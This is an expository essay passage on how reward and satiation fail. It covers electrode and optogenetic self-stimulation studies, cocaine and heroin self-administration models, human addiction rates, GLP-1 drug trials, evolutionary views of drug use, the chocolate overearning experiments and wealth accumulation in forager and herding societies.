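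Real rats do not always behave as this reasoning predicts. Rossi and Stutz's rats should have been especially likely to choose food after 23.5 hours without it. They may have chosen stimulation instead partly because hunger had made the current more rewarding too. Session length may also have contributed, because rats with continuous access eat when they pause from pressing, and a 30-minute session can end before the first long pause. The experiments used different rats, so electrode position may also explain some of the contrast. The claim that rats will starve for stimulation holds only for some electrode sites, and the evidence for it comes from rats that could eat for at most an hour a day.

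### Mice that stimulate dopamine neurons with light

An electrode activates every kind of cell near its tip. Since the 2000s, researchers have been able to target one type of cell with optogenetics, making neurons sensitive to light and switching them on with a laser. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever to stimulate dopamine neurons in part of the midbrain this way. The mice pressed as often in the second of two consecutive hours as in the first.

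When each stimulation required three or five presses instead of one, the mice pressed more and received about the same number of stimulations. They seemed to aim for a certain rate, much as Stein and Ray's rats aimed for a certain strength. They gave up more readily when the requirement rose by five presses after every stimulation, so effort can still limit a reward that doesn't satiate. In another test, the laser stayed on as long as the mouse held the lever down. The mice held it for shorter and shorter periods, which is hard to explain if the stimulation felt good from moment to moment.

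Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether foot shocks would stop mice from stimulating their own dopamine neurons. In 12 daily sessions, the mice could stimulate these neurons, in the ventral tegmental area, up to 80 times per session. After three more sessions without punishment, every third stimulation came with a mild shock. By the end of four sessions with shocks, 23 of 34 mice (68%) were still taking at least 80% of their usual number of stimulations. Ten had cut down by more than 80%, and one fell in between.

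In the same test, five of 22 mice (23%) kept working for cocaine, and none of 13 kept working for sugar at the earlier rate. The sugar result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice pressing for it. Sessions also ended after 40 stimulations, so the experiment measured persistence under punishment and could not show how much the mice would have taken without a cap.

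The two groups had pressed equally often before the shocks began, but they differed in the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions. When Pascoli and colleagues suppressed this activity in another 16 mice, only five persisted, compared with 14 without the suppression. In a later study by the same laboratory, about 60% of mice persisted. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) reports that strengthening the connection from this region to the striatum made mice that had given up persist, and weakening it made persistent mice give up, with the changes lasting six days. The mice's ability to stop thus depended on a circuit that weighs the reward against the shocks, and the stimulation had not disabled that circuit in all of them.

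### People with electrodes

A few people have had brain electrodes they could switch on themselves. Unlike rats and mice, they could describe how it felt, but they were all ill, and some of the experiments would be unacceptable today.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University described two such patients in 1963. One, a man with narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button that stimulated his septal area. He said it felt as good as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he sometimes pressed frantically because he was trying to reach one but never did. The other, a man with epilepsy, pressed most often to stimulate a site in the thalamus, even though other sites felt better. Stimulating it made him feel he was about to recall a memory, and it frustrated him that the memory never became clear.

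Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a young man whose brain Heath stimulated as part of an attempt to change the man's homosexuality. B-19 pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took the device away. Heath described him as almost overwhelmed by euphoria. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it, doubts this interpretation because the reports are much stronger evidence that B-19 wanted to press again than that he enjoyed each pulse.

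Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a clearer case of harm in 1986. A 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain found that it also produced erotic sensations, though not orgasm. At her worst she used the device all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

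She evidently still cared about what she was losing because of the stimulation, even though it never satisfied her. The rats that ate between bouts of pressing, and the mice that gave up when the shocks began, also stopped for reasons other than having had enough stimulation. An animal's other needs can therefore still interrupt its pursuit of a reward that bypasses the sensor. Whether they do so in time depends on how strong the reward is and whether food is still there when the animal turns away from the lever.

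## Drugs under unlimited access

Drug experiments use much the same method as the electrode experiments. In drug self-administration, a rat presses a lever and a pump delivers a dose through a tube into one of its veins. Unlike a pulse of current, which ends almost at once, a dose of cocaine wears off gradually. The amount in the rat's body therefore rises as it takes more, and its brain could sense and respond to that level.

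### Thirty days of cocaine or heroin

Bozarth and Wise (1985), in *Toxicity Associated with Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat*, gave rats access to either heroin or cocaine day and night for 30 days. By the end, 90% of the rats on cocaine had died, compared with 36% of those on heroin. The heroin rats gradually increased their daily intake over the first two weeks, while the cocaine rats alternated between binges and short breaks. According to a news report from the time, *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, the heroin rats kept grooming and held their weight, while the cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight.

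How rats space their doses, and how this changes with access, is better evidence about satiation than the deaths are. A drug can kill an animal that takes it at a regular rate, so the deaths alone don't prove that the rats had no limit. Bozarth and Wise also thought the high purity of their cocaine could explain some of the deaths.

### One hour a day or six

Ahmed and Koob (1998), in *Transition from Moderate to Excessive Drug Intake*, compared rats given access to cocaine for one hour a day with rats given six hours. Intake stayed low and stable in the one-hour group but rose from day to day in the six-hour group, a pattern known as escalation. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, report that the six-hour group's intake finally reached a level 200% above that of the one-hour group. The six-hour rats also took more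 per hour, regardless of dose size, so the longer sessions don't explain the difference.

Escalation is slow to reverse. In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), Ahmed and Koob cut rats' access to cocaine from six hours a day to one, and the rats' rate of intake declined only gradually. It declined faster when they had just one hour a week.

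According to *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, rats with 6 to 23 hours of access a day also escalate their intake of opiates and methamphetamine, whereas rats with one to three hours of access to nicotine a day keep to a low, stable intake for weeks. In *Altered Accumbal Dopamine Terminal Dynamics Following Chronic Heroin Self-Administration*, rats with unlimited heroin in six-hour sessions took more in the first hour of later sessions. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* reports that reward thresholds rose steadily in rats with long access to cocaine, as they did in Johnson and Kenny's rats on cheesecake and bacon. In the cocaine rats, the thresholds rose before drug intake increased.

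Long access may speed up escalation without being necessary for it. *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, a January 2026 study of genetically varied rats, found that intake was already higher in the second short session than in the first, and was still rising in the third week of long sessions. The study attributes escalation to the growing pull of the drug and its cues rather than to tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use.

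### How rats space their doses

Within a session, rats take cocaine at remarkably regular intervals. Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), in *Satiety threshold*, found that they could calculate these intervals from three quantities: the size of the dose, the half-life of cocaine in the body and a level they called the satiety threshold. Above this level a rat is unlikely to press, and when the drug falls back to it, the rat almost certainly will. If cocaine leaves the body at a constant half-life, the time between doses is

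interval = half-life × log₂(1 + dose ÷ threshold)

*The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration* assumes that cocaine has an average half-life of 500 seconds. Suppose a rat presses for another dose when its cocaine level falls to a threshold of 3 units, and each dose adds 3 units. A dose taken at the threshold raises the level to 6. One half-life later, the level is back at 3 and the rat presses again.

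| Threshold | Size of dose | Minutes between doses | Doses per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 36.9 |

Tripling the dose raises the hourly total by only a quarter, because the rat waits longer between doses. Doubling the threshold raises the total by 71%, because the body clears more of the drug each minute when the level is high. Real rats show both patterns. They take larger doses less often, so their total changes little, and rats that have escalated their intake take more of the drug at every dose size. Escalation therefore looks like the result of a higher threshold that still limits intake.

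Experimenters have also interfered with what seems to be the sensor, the dopamine response in the nucleus accumbens. Cocaine raises dopamine there, and rats tend to take another dose when it has fallen by a certain amount from its high level. Rats take more cocaine when given drugs that weaken dopamine's effect there, and less when given drugs that strengthen it. A rat with partly blocked receptors takes more to make up an apparent shortfall, like the eater whose sensor registers only a third of each portion.

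*Differential effects of acute and chronic antagonist and an irreversible antagonist treatment* reports that many dopamine blockers have failed in clinical trials for cocaine use disorder. It also reports that weeks of treatment with such drugs usually leave animals' dopamine systems oversensitive.

The threshold also doesn't seem to depend on how hard a rat will work. *Dramatic increase in lever-pressing activity in rats after training* describes rats that learned to press many more times for each dose. When a single press was enough again, they pressed far more than before training, but the intervals between their doses had not changed.

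The same research group argues that cocaine itself induces pressing while its level lies between the satiety threshold and a second, lower threshold, so some of this pressing may not reflect a need for the drug. In one of its experiments, six rats gave up when a large dose required about 364 presses on average. After sessions in which doses required few presses, the same rats pressed about 333 times without receiving any cocaine while the last of the drug left their bodies. If pressing stops once the level is low enough, cocaine differs from food, which an animal wants most when it has none.

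A rat can regulate its cocaine intake closely and still take a lethal amount, because the limit on its intake seems to depend on the drug's effect on the brain rather than on heart damage or weight loss. No animal in the wild could have kept such a high concentration of cocaine in its body for days, so there was no selection for a limit that would prevent this harm.

### Cocaine as a need

Keramati, Ahmed and colleagues used the drive formula to model these findings. In the model, cocaine quickly raises an internal quantity, probably related to dopamine, towards its set point, and the quantity falls as the drug wears off. Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and the set point gradually falls back without the drug, staying within fixed upper and lower bounds.

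Suppose the set point rises by 1 for every hour of access to cocaine and falls by 1 for every seven hours without it. After a daily session of one hour, the set point recovers in seven of the 23 hours before the next session. After three hours of access, recovery takes all 21 remaining hours. After six hours, the set point has risen by 6 and falls by only about 2.6 before the next session, so it climbs by about 3.4 a day until it reaches its upper bound. The model therefore implies that escalation requires a minimum session length, and experiments have found one. In the model's simulations, the minimum was also three hours.

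The homeostatic model differs from Tsibulsky and Norman's on when a rat should press. In theirs, the rat presses as soon as the drug level drops to the threshold, so the level stays above the threshold. In the homeostatic model, too much is as bad as too little. If the set point is 10 and a dose adds 4, the rat does best to press when the level has fallen to 8, which raises it to 12.

Keramati and colleagues tested this by secretly shrinking the dose, giving 21 rats an hour of 1-milligram doses followed by an hour of 0.125-milligram doses. If a rat waits for its drug level to fall to 8 before pressing, the smaller dose might raise the level only to 9, and the rat should quickly press again. A rat that always stays above its threshold would have no shortfall to make up. The first two intervals after the change were shorter than the later ones, as the homeostatic model predicts.

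This result suggests that rats avoid having too much cocaine as well as losing interest once they have enough. Avoidance is harder for a strong stimulus to overcome than loss of interest, as the comparison with Tinbergen's scheme showed. The result also counts against the view that these rats take cocaine only out of habit. Habits change slowly, so a rat acting from habit would keep taking cocaine past the set point and then stay away too long, instead of keeping a steady rhythm.

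The model also offers an explanation of compulsive use. In an earlier experiment, each dose came with an electric shock, and rats with one-hour and six-hour access both almost stopped pressing the lever within 45 minutes. When the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within one session, while the one-hour rats still pressed less after three. In the simulations, rats with a high set point need cocaine badly enough to try the lever occasionally, so they learn that the shocks have stopped. Their quick return can look like indifference to punishment, even though the shocks had suppressed pressing in both groups.

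A weakness of the model is its assumption that cocaine has no value to an animal already at its set point, which means every rat that learns to take it must have started with a deficit. Most laboratory rats do learn, and Keramati and colleagues suggest this is because bare cages leave the reward system understimulated. But they have no way to measure the deficit except by the drug-taking it is supposed to explain. The biology is also uncertain. The shortage of D2 receptors in many people with drug addictions could amount to a raised set point, but studies of rats whose drug intake has escalated have not consistently found this shortage.

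### A reward that cannot be predicted away

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, located the fault in learning rather than in the set point. His model builds on a standard theory in which an animal estimates how much reward each situation leads to, called the situation's value. When the outcome is better than estimated, the difference, called the prediction error, raises the estimate. Once the estimate is right, the error is zero and learning stops.

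Dopamine seems to carry this error signal. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* recounts that most of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys fired more for an unexpected reward and less when an expected one failed to come. They did not react to a fully expected reward.

Redish's idea was that addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expects. In his model the error after a drug can never fall below some positive amount D. In simplified form, with a reward of R,

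error = R − value + D, or D if that is larger

new value = old value + learning rate × error

Let R be 1, D be 0.2 and the learning rate be 0.5. A natural reward follows the same rules with D set to 0.

| Experience | Natural reward: error | Value afterwards | Drug: error | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
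| 4th | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5th | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 100th | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.75 |

The value of the natural reward settles at 1, while the value of the drug grows by 0.1 with every dose after the third. The drug's value keeps growing because of the minimum error, not because the drug is a bigger reward. Without that minimum, its value would settle at 1.2.

In Redish's own simulations D was much smaller, at 0.025, so the drug began as an ordinary reward and became dominant only after hundreds of doses. In the model, users still turn down the drug for a large enough alternative, but the longer they have used it, the larger the alternative has to be. Redish considered it "highly unlikely" that value grows without bound in real brains. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was much the same.

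One prediction is that an effect called blocking should not occur with drugs. If a rat has learned that a tone signals food, and an experimenter then presents the tone together with a light before the food, the rat learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. If a drug replaces the food, there should always be an error, so the rat should learn about the light too.

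Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction with cocaine and found that blocking did occur. The evidence for nicotine is mixed, since *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* reports no blocking in the rats that responded most strongly to the drug. Later theorists have amended the model to allow for blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) does so by adding a reward threshold that rises with long use, which brings the model closer to the idea of a moving set point.

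Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, more directly tested the central claim that a drug's value keeps growing. They recorded from the dopamine neurons of rats that had learned to associate one sound with sugar water and another with the opioid remifentanil. If the drug's value kept growing, the neurons should have responded more to its sound. The same neurons responded about equally to both sounds, although the rats would work harder for the opioid.

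Every signal, including a sound that led to nothing, produced a stronger response in these rats' neurons than in those of rats that had never had opioids. A second experiment, with water alone and water plus the drug, gave a similar result. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that opioids increase the response to rewards and their signals in general. They studied only male rats and only opioids, so Redish's account could still hold for cocaine. However, *Disordered gambling* points out that his model implies only drugs can create addiction, yet people also become addicted to gambling.

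### Saccharin, company and cocaine

Most of these experiments offered the rats a drug or nothing. In the late 1970s Bruce Alexander and his colleagues in Canada built Rat Park, a large enclosure where rats lived together and could drink morphine solution. These rats drank much less morphine than rats living alone in standard cages. Keramati and colleagues cite many later studies in which companions, novel objects or other rewards reduced drug use. The Rat Park finding is less secure, because Petrie (1996) tried to reproduce the effect of housing on morphine drinking and failed.

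Experiments that let rats choose between a drug and another reward give clearer results. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats press one lever for intravenous cocaine or another for water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference. Eleven rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their intake escalated. They also preferred saccharin when they then faced the same choice for ten days.

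Saccharin is itself an exaggerated stimulus, since it is very sweet and supplies no energy, but the rats made the same choice with ordinary sugar. The timing of the choice matters more than the type of sweetener. In later work from the same laboratory, Vandaele and colleagues (2016) found that rats shifted towards cocaine when they had to choose while still under its influence. Cocaine suppresses appetite, so a rat that has just taken it has less reason to want anything sweet, and one dose can therefore make the next more likely.

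Social contact is at least as strong an alternative to drugs. In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door to a second rat. Given the choice, the rats almost always opened the door, even when they had met the researchers' criteria for addiction. Delaying the meeting or punishing the rat for choosing it weakened the preference.

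Like the rats that left the stimulation lever to eat, these rats stopped because they valued something else more at that moment, and they were not necessarily satiated with the drug. The results also show a limitation of the experiments with continuous access to cocaine, which recorded how rats behave when nothing else in the cage interests them as much as the drug.

### How many users become dependent

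Most people who try an addictive drug do not become dependent on it, though nicotine is an exception. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a survey of about 43,000 American adults to estimate the share of users who would ever become dependent. The US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health can be used to calculate the share of past-year users who had a use disorder.

| Drug | Users who ever become dependent | Past-year users with a use disorder |
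|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 68% | – |
| Alcohol | 23% | about 16% |
| Cocaine | 21% | about 26% |
| Cannabis | 9% | about 31% |
| Methamphetamine | – | about two-thirds |

The columns measure different things. A use disorder requires only two of eleven symptoms, so it includes much milder problems than dependence. The second column also leaves out everyone who tried a drug once and lost interest, which raises the figures, especially for methamphetamine. Cannabis has also become stronger since the earlier survey. Even so, the figures for nicotine and methamphetamine are high enough to show that more than a small minority of users have trouble stopping. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020) say that only a small minority become compulsive, by which they mean the most severe form, in which people continue despite serious harm.

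Dependence also usually ends. In a companion paper, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that half of people dependent on cocaine recover within about five years, compared with 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. Household surveys miss people who have died or are in prison, so the true outcomes are probably somewhat worse.

The Vietnam War provided something close to a natural experiment on access to drugs. American soldiers there could buy cheap and very pure heroin, and about one in five reported becoming addicted to opiates. The sociologist Lee Robins followed them after they came home. According to her 1993 review, only 5% of the men who had been addicted relapsed within ten months, and 12% within three years. Heroin was more expensive and weaker in the United States, but the men's surroundings, company and daily lives had also changed, so the low relapse rate can't be attributed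 to reduced access alone. If heroin had raised a set point in these men, the set point either fell quickly or did not force them to resume using the drug.

### Semaglutide and alcohol

The GLP-1 drugs used for weight loss also seem to affect drinking. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder a weekly injection of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Before and after treatment, participants could drink their favourite alcohol in a laboratory. Those on semaglutide drank less there by the end. In daily life they had less craving and fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on significantly fewer days.

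People started drinking as often as before but stopped earlier, as we would expect from a drug that brings satiation forward. But the trial was small and short. Semaglutide also slows stomach emptying, which changes how fast alcohol reaches the blood, and alcohol contains calories. The result therefore does not show that semaglutide would work as well for cocaine or heroin, which reach the brain without passing through the gut.

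In an earlier trial of another GLP-1 drug, Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 people with alcohol use disorder either exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks, along with standard therapy. Both groups cut their heavy drinking by similar amounts. In an exploratory analysis, exenatide reduced drinking among participants with obesity but seemed to increase it among the leanest.

### Whether drugs are new

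The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge set out the standard mismatch account in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997). Good feelings evolved as signals that an animal had gained something useful, such as food or a mate. Pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are recent inventions that act on the brain's reward system without any such gain, producing what Nesse and Berridge call a false signal of a benefit. Because wanting and liking depend on partly separate mechanisms, a drug can also keep increasing a user's desire for it after the pleasure has faded.

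Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the Paradox of Drug Reward in Human Evolution*, object that the drugs themselves are old, so novelty does not explain why people seek them out. Nicotine, cocaine and morphine are plant compounds, and many such compounds evolved to poison animals that eat the plants. Human ancestors ate plants containing toxins for millions of years and evolved liver enzymes that break the toxins down. On this view, a brain that has long faced these chemicals should find them aversive, which makes their appeal a puzzle.

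In response to this objection, some researchers have proposed that people evolved to take some plant toxins in controlled amounts, perhaps because the toxins harm parasites more than they harm the user. Roulette and colleagues (2014) looked for evidence of this among the Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin who smoke heavily and often have intestinal worms. Among 206 men, those with more of a nicotine by-product in their saliva had fewer worms. Deworming medicine may also have lowered the men's nicotine levels two weeks after treatment. The correlation could have other causes. Tobacco also reached Africa only a few centuries ago, so any such regulation would have to have evolved through the use of other plants.

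Carrigan and colleagues (2015) reconstructed ancient versions of a digestive enzyme and found that a mutation about 10 million years ago made it some 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. The mutation probably helped apes that ate fermenting fruit off the ground.

Our ancestors' long exposure to dilute drugs gives us little protection against concentrated ones. A person who chews coca leaves absorbs cocaine slowly, along with a bitter taste and a mouthful of fibre. Injected or smoked cocaine reaches the brain within seconds, and its taste no longer gives any warning. Fermenting fruit fills the stomach long before it supplies as much alcohol as a few glasses of spirits. Nesse and Berridge's case that drugs are evolutionarily novel is therefore stronger for their purity and speed than for the substances themselves. Any evolved defences against plant toxins rely on bitterness, nausea and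 bulk, and people have found ways to take drugs that avoid all three.

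## Earning and storing more than one can use

Food and drugs act on the body, so the body can in principle measure how much it has had. Money is useful only for getting other things, and no organ registers how much of it a person owns. In the drive formula, money has no internal level and so no obvious set point. The same is partly true of stored grain, because eating it makes a person full but adding to the store doesn't.

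### Whether money has a satiation point

The usefulness of a means could still be limited by how much people can use of what it provides. Suppose a household eats one basket of grain a day. If grain rots after three days, storing more than three baskets is useless. If it keeps for a year, 365 baskets are useful, and if the household expects to lose half its stock to mice and thieves, it needs 730. If it can also trade the grain for cattle or leave it to its children, there is no clear point at which to stop, even though its appetite hasn't changed.

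Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, suggest another reason wealth might lack a natural stopping point. They distinguish preferences that formed early in evolution, such as that for warmth, from learned preferences, such as those for jewellery or a higher salary. People judge the first kind on a stable internal scale and the second by comparison. In a winter telephone survey of 31 Chinese cities, people with warmer rooms were happier with them, both within a city and between cities. Within a city, people with more valuable jewellery were also happier with it, but residents of cities with more valuable jewellery were no happier with theirs. If people judge their wealth by comparison too, the amount that feels like enough will rise as their neighbours get richer.

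Research on income and happiness has not found a general satiation point. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that the happiness of most Americans in their data kept rising with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness, and each extra dollar went with a smaller gain than the last. Happiness leveled off only among the least happy fifth or so, at around $100,000 a year.

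Yet most people say they want only a limited amount of money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their ideal life and choose a lottery prize, from $10,000 up to $100 billion. In most countries, the majority chose $10 million or less. A minority in every country chose the largest prize. These choices were hypothetical, and someone who received $10 million might then want more.

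### Chocolates that nobody could keep

In real life, it's hard to tell whether someone has earned too much, because they may be saving for retirement, illness or their children. Christopher Hsee, Jiao Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to remove these reasons for saving (*Overearning*, 2013).

Each participant sat at a computer wearing headphones. For five minutes they could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key that interrupted it with a short burst of unpleasant noise, like wood being sawn. A set number of noises earned one chocolate, and the screen showed the running total. In the next five minutes they could eat the chocolates but not earn more, and they had to leave behind any they did not eat. They knew all this in advance. Participants were instructed that their only objective was to be as happy as possible during the experiment, according to the paper's description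 quoted in *Overearning* (Bownds, 2013).

High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, leaving about 60% uneaten. The low earners earned 2.5. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, a separate group who heard the procedure described thought about four chocolates would be ideal, which is close to what the high earners ate but far fewer than they earned.

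Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", a tendency to earn until tired rather than until one has enough. As evidence, they report that people did about the same amount of work at either earning rate. HuffPost likewise reports that both groups listened to the noise for about the same time, but the average earnings suggest a somewhat larger difference.

| | High earners | Low earners |
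|---|---|---|
| Noises per chocolate | 20 | 120 |
| Chocolates earned | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Noises needed to earn that many | 214 | 300 |
| Noises needed to earn four | 80 | 480 |

The high earners apparently worked less, but still more than twice as much as they needed to. The low earners averaged at least one noise a second for five minutes and still earned fewer than four chocolates. They wasted little, probably because of the effort or the time limit rather than because they had enough.

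In the second experiment, earning too much also made the reward less enjoyable. Participants earned jokes, and the computer showed them all within three minutes, so more jokes meant less time for each. The ideal number averaged 6.6, which allows about 27 seconds per joke. Participants earned an average of 11.3, which allows only 16. The researchers asked another group beforehand how many jokes they wanted. This group earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier at the end, according to Chicago Booth Review.

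The third experiment tested a cap on earnings. Participants now earned a chocolate for only ten noises, and they knew that a message would tell them at some point whether they could earn more. At 12 chocolates, some learned that they had reached the limit but could keep listening to the noise. Others learned that they could continue earning. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the capped group listened to less noise and more music, and rated themselves as happier. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* reports that the capped group earned about nine chocolates on average. If that is right, some of them stopped before the cap.

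### Habit, obedience and caution

The behaviour analyst Andy Lattal dismissed the study in Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning?*. He argued that people do more of whatever is reinforced, so something in the task must have reinforced the extra presses, and the researchers never identified it. In his view, persistence at a task need not be mindless, and the experiment showed only that students earned more chocolates than they ate.

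If people had pressed out of habit or enjoyment, the capped group should have kept pressing too, so the cap partly rules out those explanations. But the cap also stopped the total on the screen from rising, and watching it rise may have been what rewarded people. That would still be a failure to stop at enough, though it would be more about scores than chocolates.

Corgnet, Gächter and González (2020), in *Working Too Much for Too Little*, found that people continued with a repetitive, tiring task even after the pay had become negligible, especially when the rewards were highly unpredictable. Unpredictability can't be the main explanation of the chocolate result, though, because those rewards came at fixed intervals.

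A harder objection to answer is that participants did what they thought the experimenter wanted. Someone seated at a key that earns chocolates may assume they are supposed to press it. If so, they would learn that stopping is acceptable when the experimenter asks how many jokes they want or announces a limit. The extra happiness suggests that stopping was good for them, but it doesn't show why they hadn't stopped earlier.

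People may also have earned extra as a precaution. In Dohmen and Shvartsman's *Overexertion of Effort under Working Time Autonomy and Feedback Provision* (2023), participants judged the number of dots on a screen and won a bonus of 360 points for 34 correct answers. The regular session of 45 judgements was enough for about 90% of them, but they could buy five more judgements for 40 points. Participants who could not see their score bought significantly more of this unnecessary work than those who could. Hsee's participants could see how many chocolates they had but had to guess how many they would want, which might justify earning one or two spare chocolates but is unlikely to justify six.

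Dutch researchers found overearning again in two laboratory studies, reported in *When enough is not enough* (2020). In the first, with 153 participants, people who scored higher on a greed questionnaire overearned more. A follow-up survey suggested that greedy people cared more about pursuing wealth, but not that they minded the work less. The second study tested 185 people and retested 133 of them, who still overearned, but less than before. Unfamiliarity with the task therefore seems to explain some of the effect, and the link with greed makes it less likely that the rest is only obedience to the experimenter. Neither study shows how people would behave over years, with money they could keep.

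### What stopped foragers from accumulating

For most of human history, people lived by hunting and gathering, often moving camp several times a year. Meat and fruit spoiled, and people had to carry whatever they wanted to keep. The anthropologist Richard Lee estimated that the possessions of a Ju/'hoansi forager in the Kalahari weighed less than 12 kilograms.

Other people also limited how much a forager could keep. Nicolas Peterson (1993) described "demand sharing", in which foragers give mainly because others ask and refusing is difficult. James Woodburn (1982) reported that Hadza men in Tanzania spent much of their time gambling for metal-tipped arrows, knives and other goods, which kept any one man from holding many for long. Peterson also noted that people hid things to avoid requests, so at least some of them would have kept more if they could, though someone who hides tobacco for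 tomorrow does not necessarily want an unlimited supply.

Foragers could still prepare for hard times by giving gifts that obliged others to help them later. Polly Wiessner studied hxaro, a Ju/'hoansi system of delayed gift exchange in which each person had partners in other camps. In a drought, someone could live with a partner whose area had food. More than two-thirds of the possessions she recorded had come through these exchanges. Giving away an extra necklace was therefore a better way to save than keeping it.

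### Storage and inheritance

In *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (2009), Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues compared 21 populations across four kinds of economy. They measured how closely children's wealth followed their parents' for three forms of wealth: material (such as land, livestock and household goods), relational (such as partners in food sharing) and embodied (such as strength and skill). A transmission figure of 0.43 means that parents who are 10% richer than others have children who are about 4.3% richer.

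Ethnographers who knew each society also judged how much each form of wealth contributed to a household's well-being, and the researchers used these judgements to weight the averages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

| Economy | Weight of material wealth | Transmission of material wealth | Transmission of all wealth | Gini, all wealth |
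|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 15% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Horticulture | 21% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herding | 61% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farming | 59% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Horticulturalists grow crops, usually with hand tools on land that isn't scarce, yet they were about as equal as foragers. Producing food is therefore not enough to create large, lasting differences in wealth. Herds and scarce farmland can, because a family can keep them, add to them and pass them on.

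Archaeological evidence shows a similar order. Kohler and colleagues (2017) estimated inequality from house sizes at 63 sites and found median Gini coefficients of 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for horticulturalists and 0.35 for farmers. House size is only a rough guide to wealth, and it misses wealth held as animals or favours owed.

Foragers could also become very unequal where food was concentrated and could be stored. On the northwest coast of North America, people dried and smoked huge catches of salmon, lived in permanent winter villages and had hereditary ranks and slaves. Alain Testart (1982) argued that storage on this scale separated such societies from mobile foragers more sharply than farming did. Smith and Codding (2021) tested several explanations for inequality with data from 89 foraging societies along the Pacific coast. They found more inequality where people depended on and owned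 concentrated resources, mainly salmon, than where they relied on wild plants. This suggests that control of fishing places mattered as well as the ability to preserve the fish.

### No inner limit, or a sensible response

These comparisons show that accumulation increased when the external limits weakened, which can be read in two ways. The first is that people never had an inner limit on stores, because spoilage, weight and other people's demands always stopped accumulation too early for selection to favour one. This case would then belong with those where scarcity or effort had set the limit. Hsee and colleagues suggest something similar when they speculate that overearning is left over from a time when people accumulated to survive and could hardly imagine having too much.

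Evolution can produce a limit on storing, at least in rats. Fantino and Cabanac (1980) found that rats carried food back to their cages in proportion to how far their weight had fallen below normal, and stopped once it had recovered. But this limit depends on the rat's weight, not on how much food it has stored.

On the second reading, people store more because storing has become more useful. One bad winter can wipe out a herd, so a family with many animals is safer than a family with just enough. The extra animals may be the only insurance available, even if keeping them looks like greed from outside. Næss and Bårdsen (2010) found that Saami reindeer herders in Norway who started with larger herds still tended to have larger ones after bad years.

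Attachment to possessions also seems to vary with circumstances. Apicella and colleagues (2014) gave Hadza people one of two similar items at random and offered to swap it for the other. People in remote camps swapped about half the time, as we would expect if owning the item made no difference to them. Those who lived nearer to markets and tourists usually kept what they had. This counts against a fixed human urge to keep whatever one has, although the study did not test whether people accumulate things.

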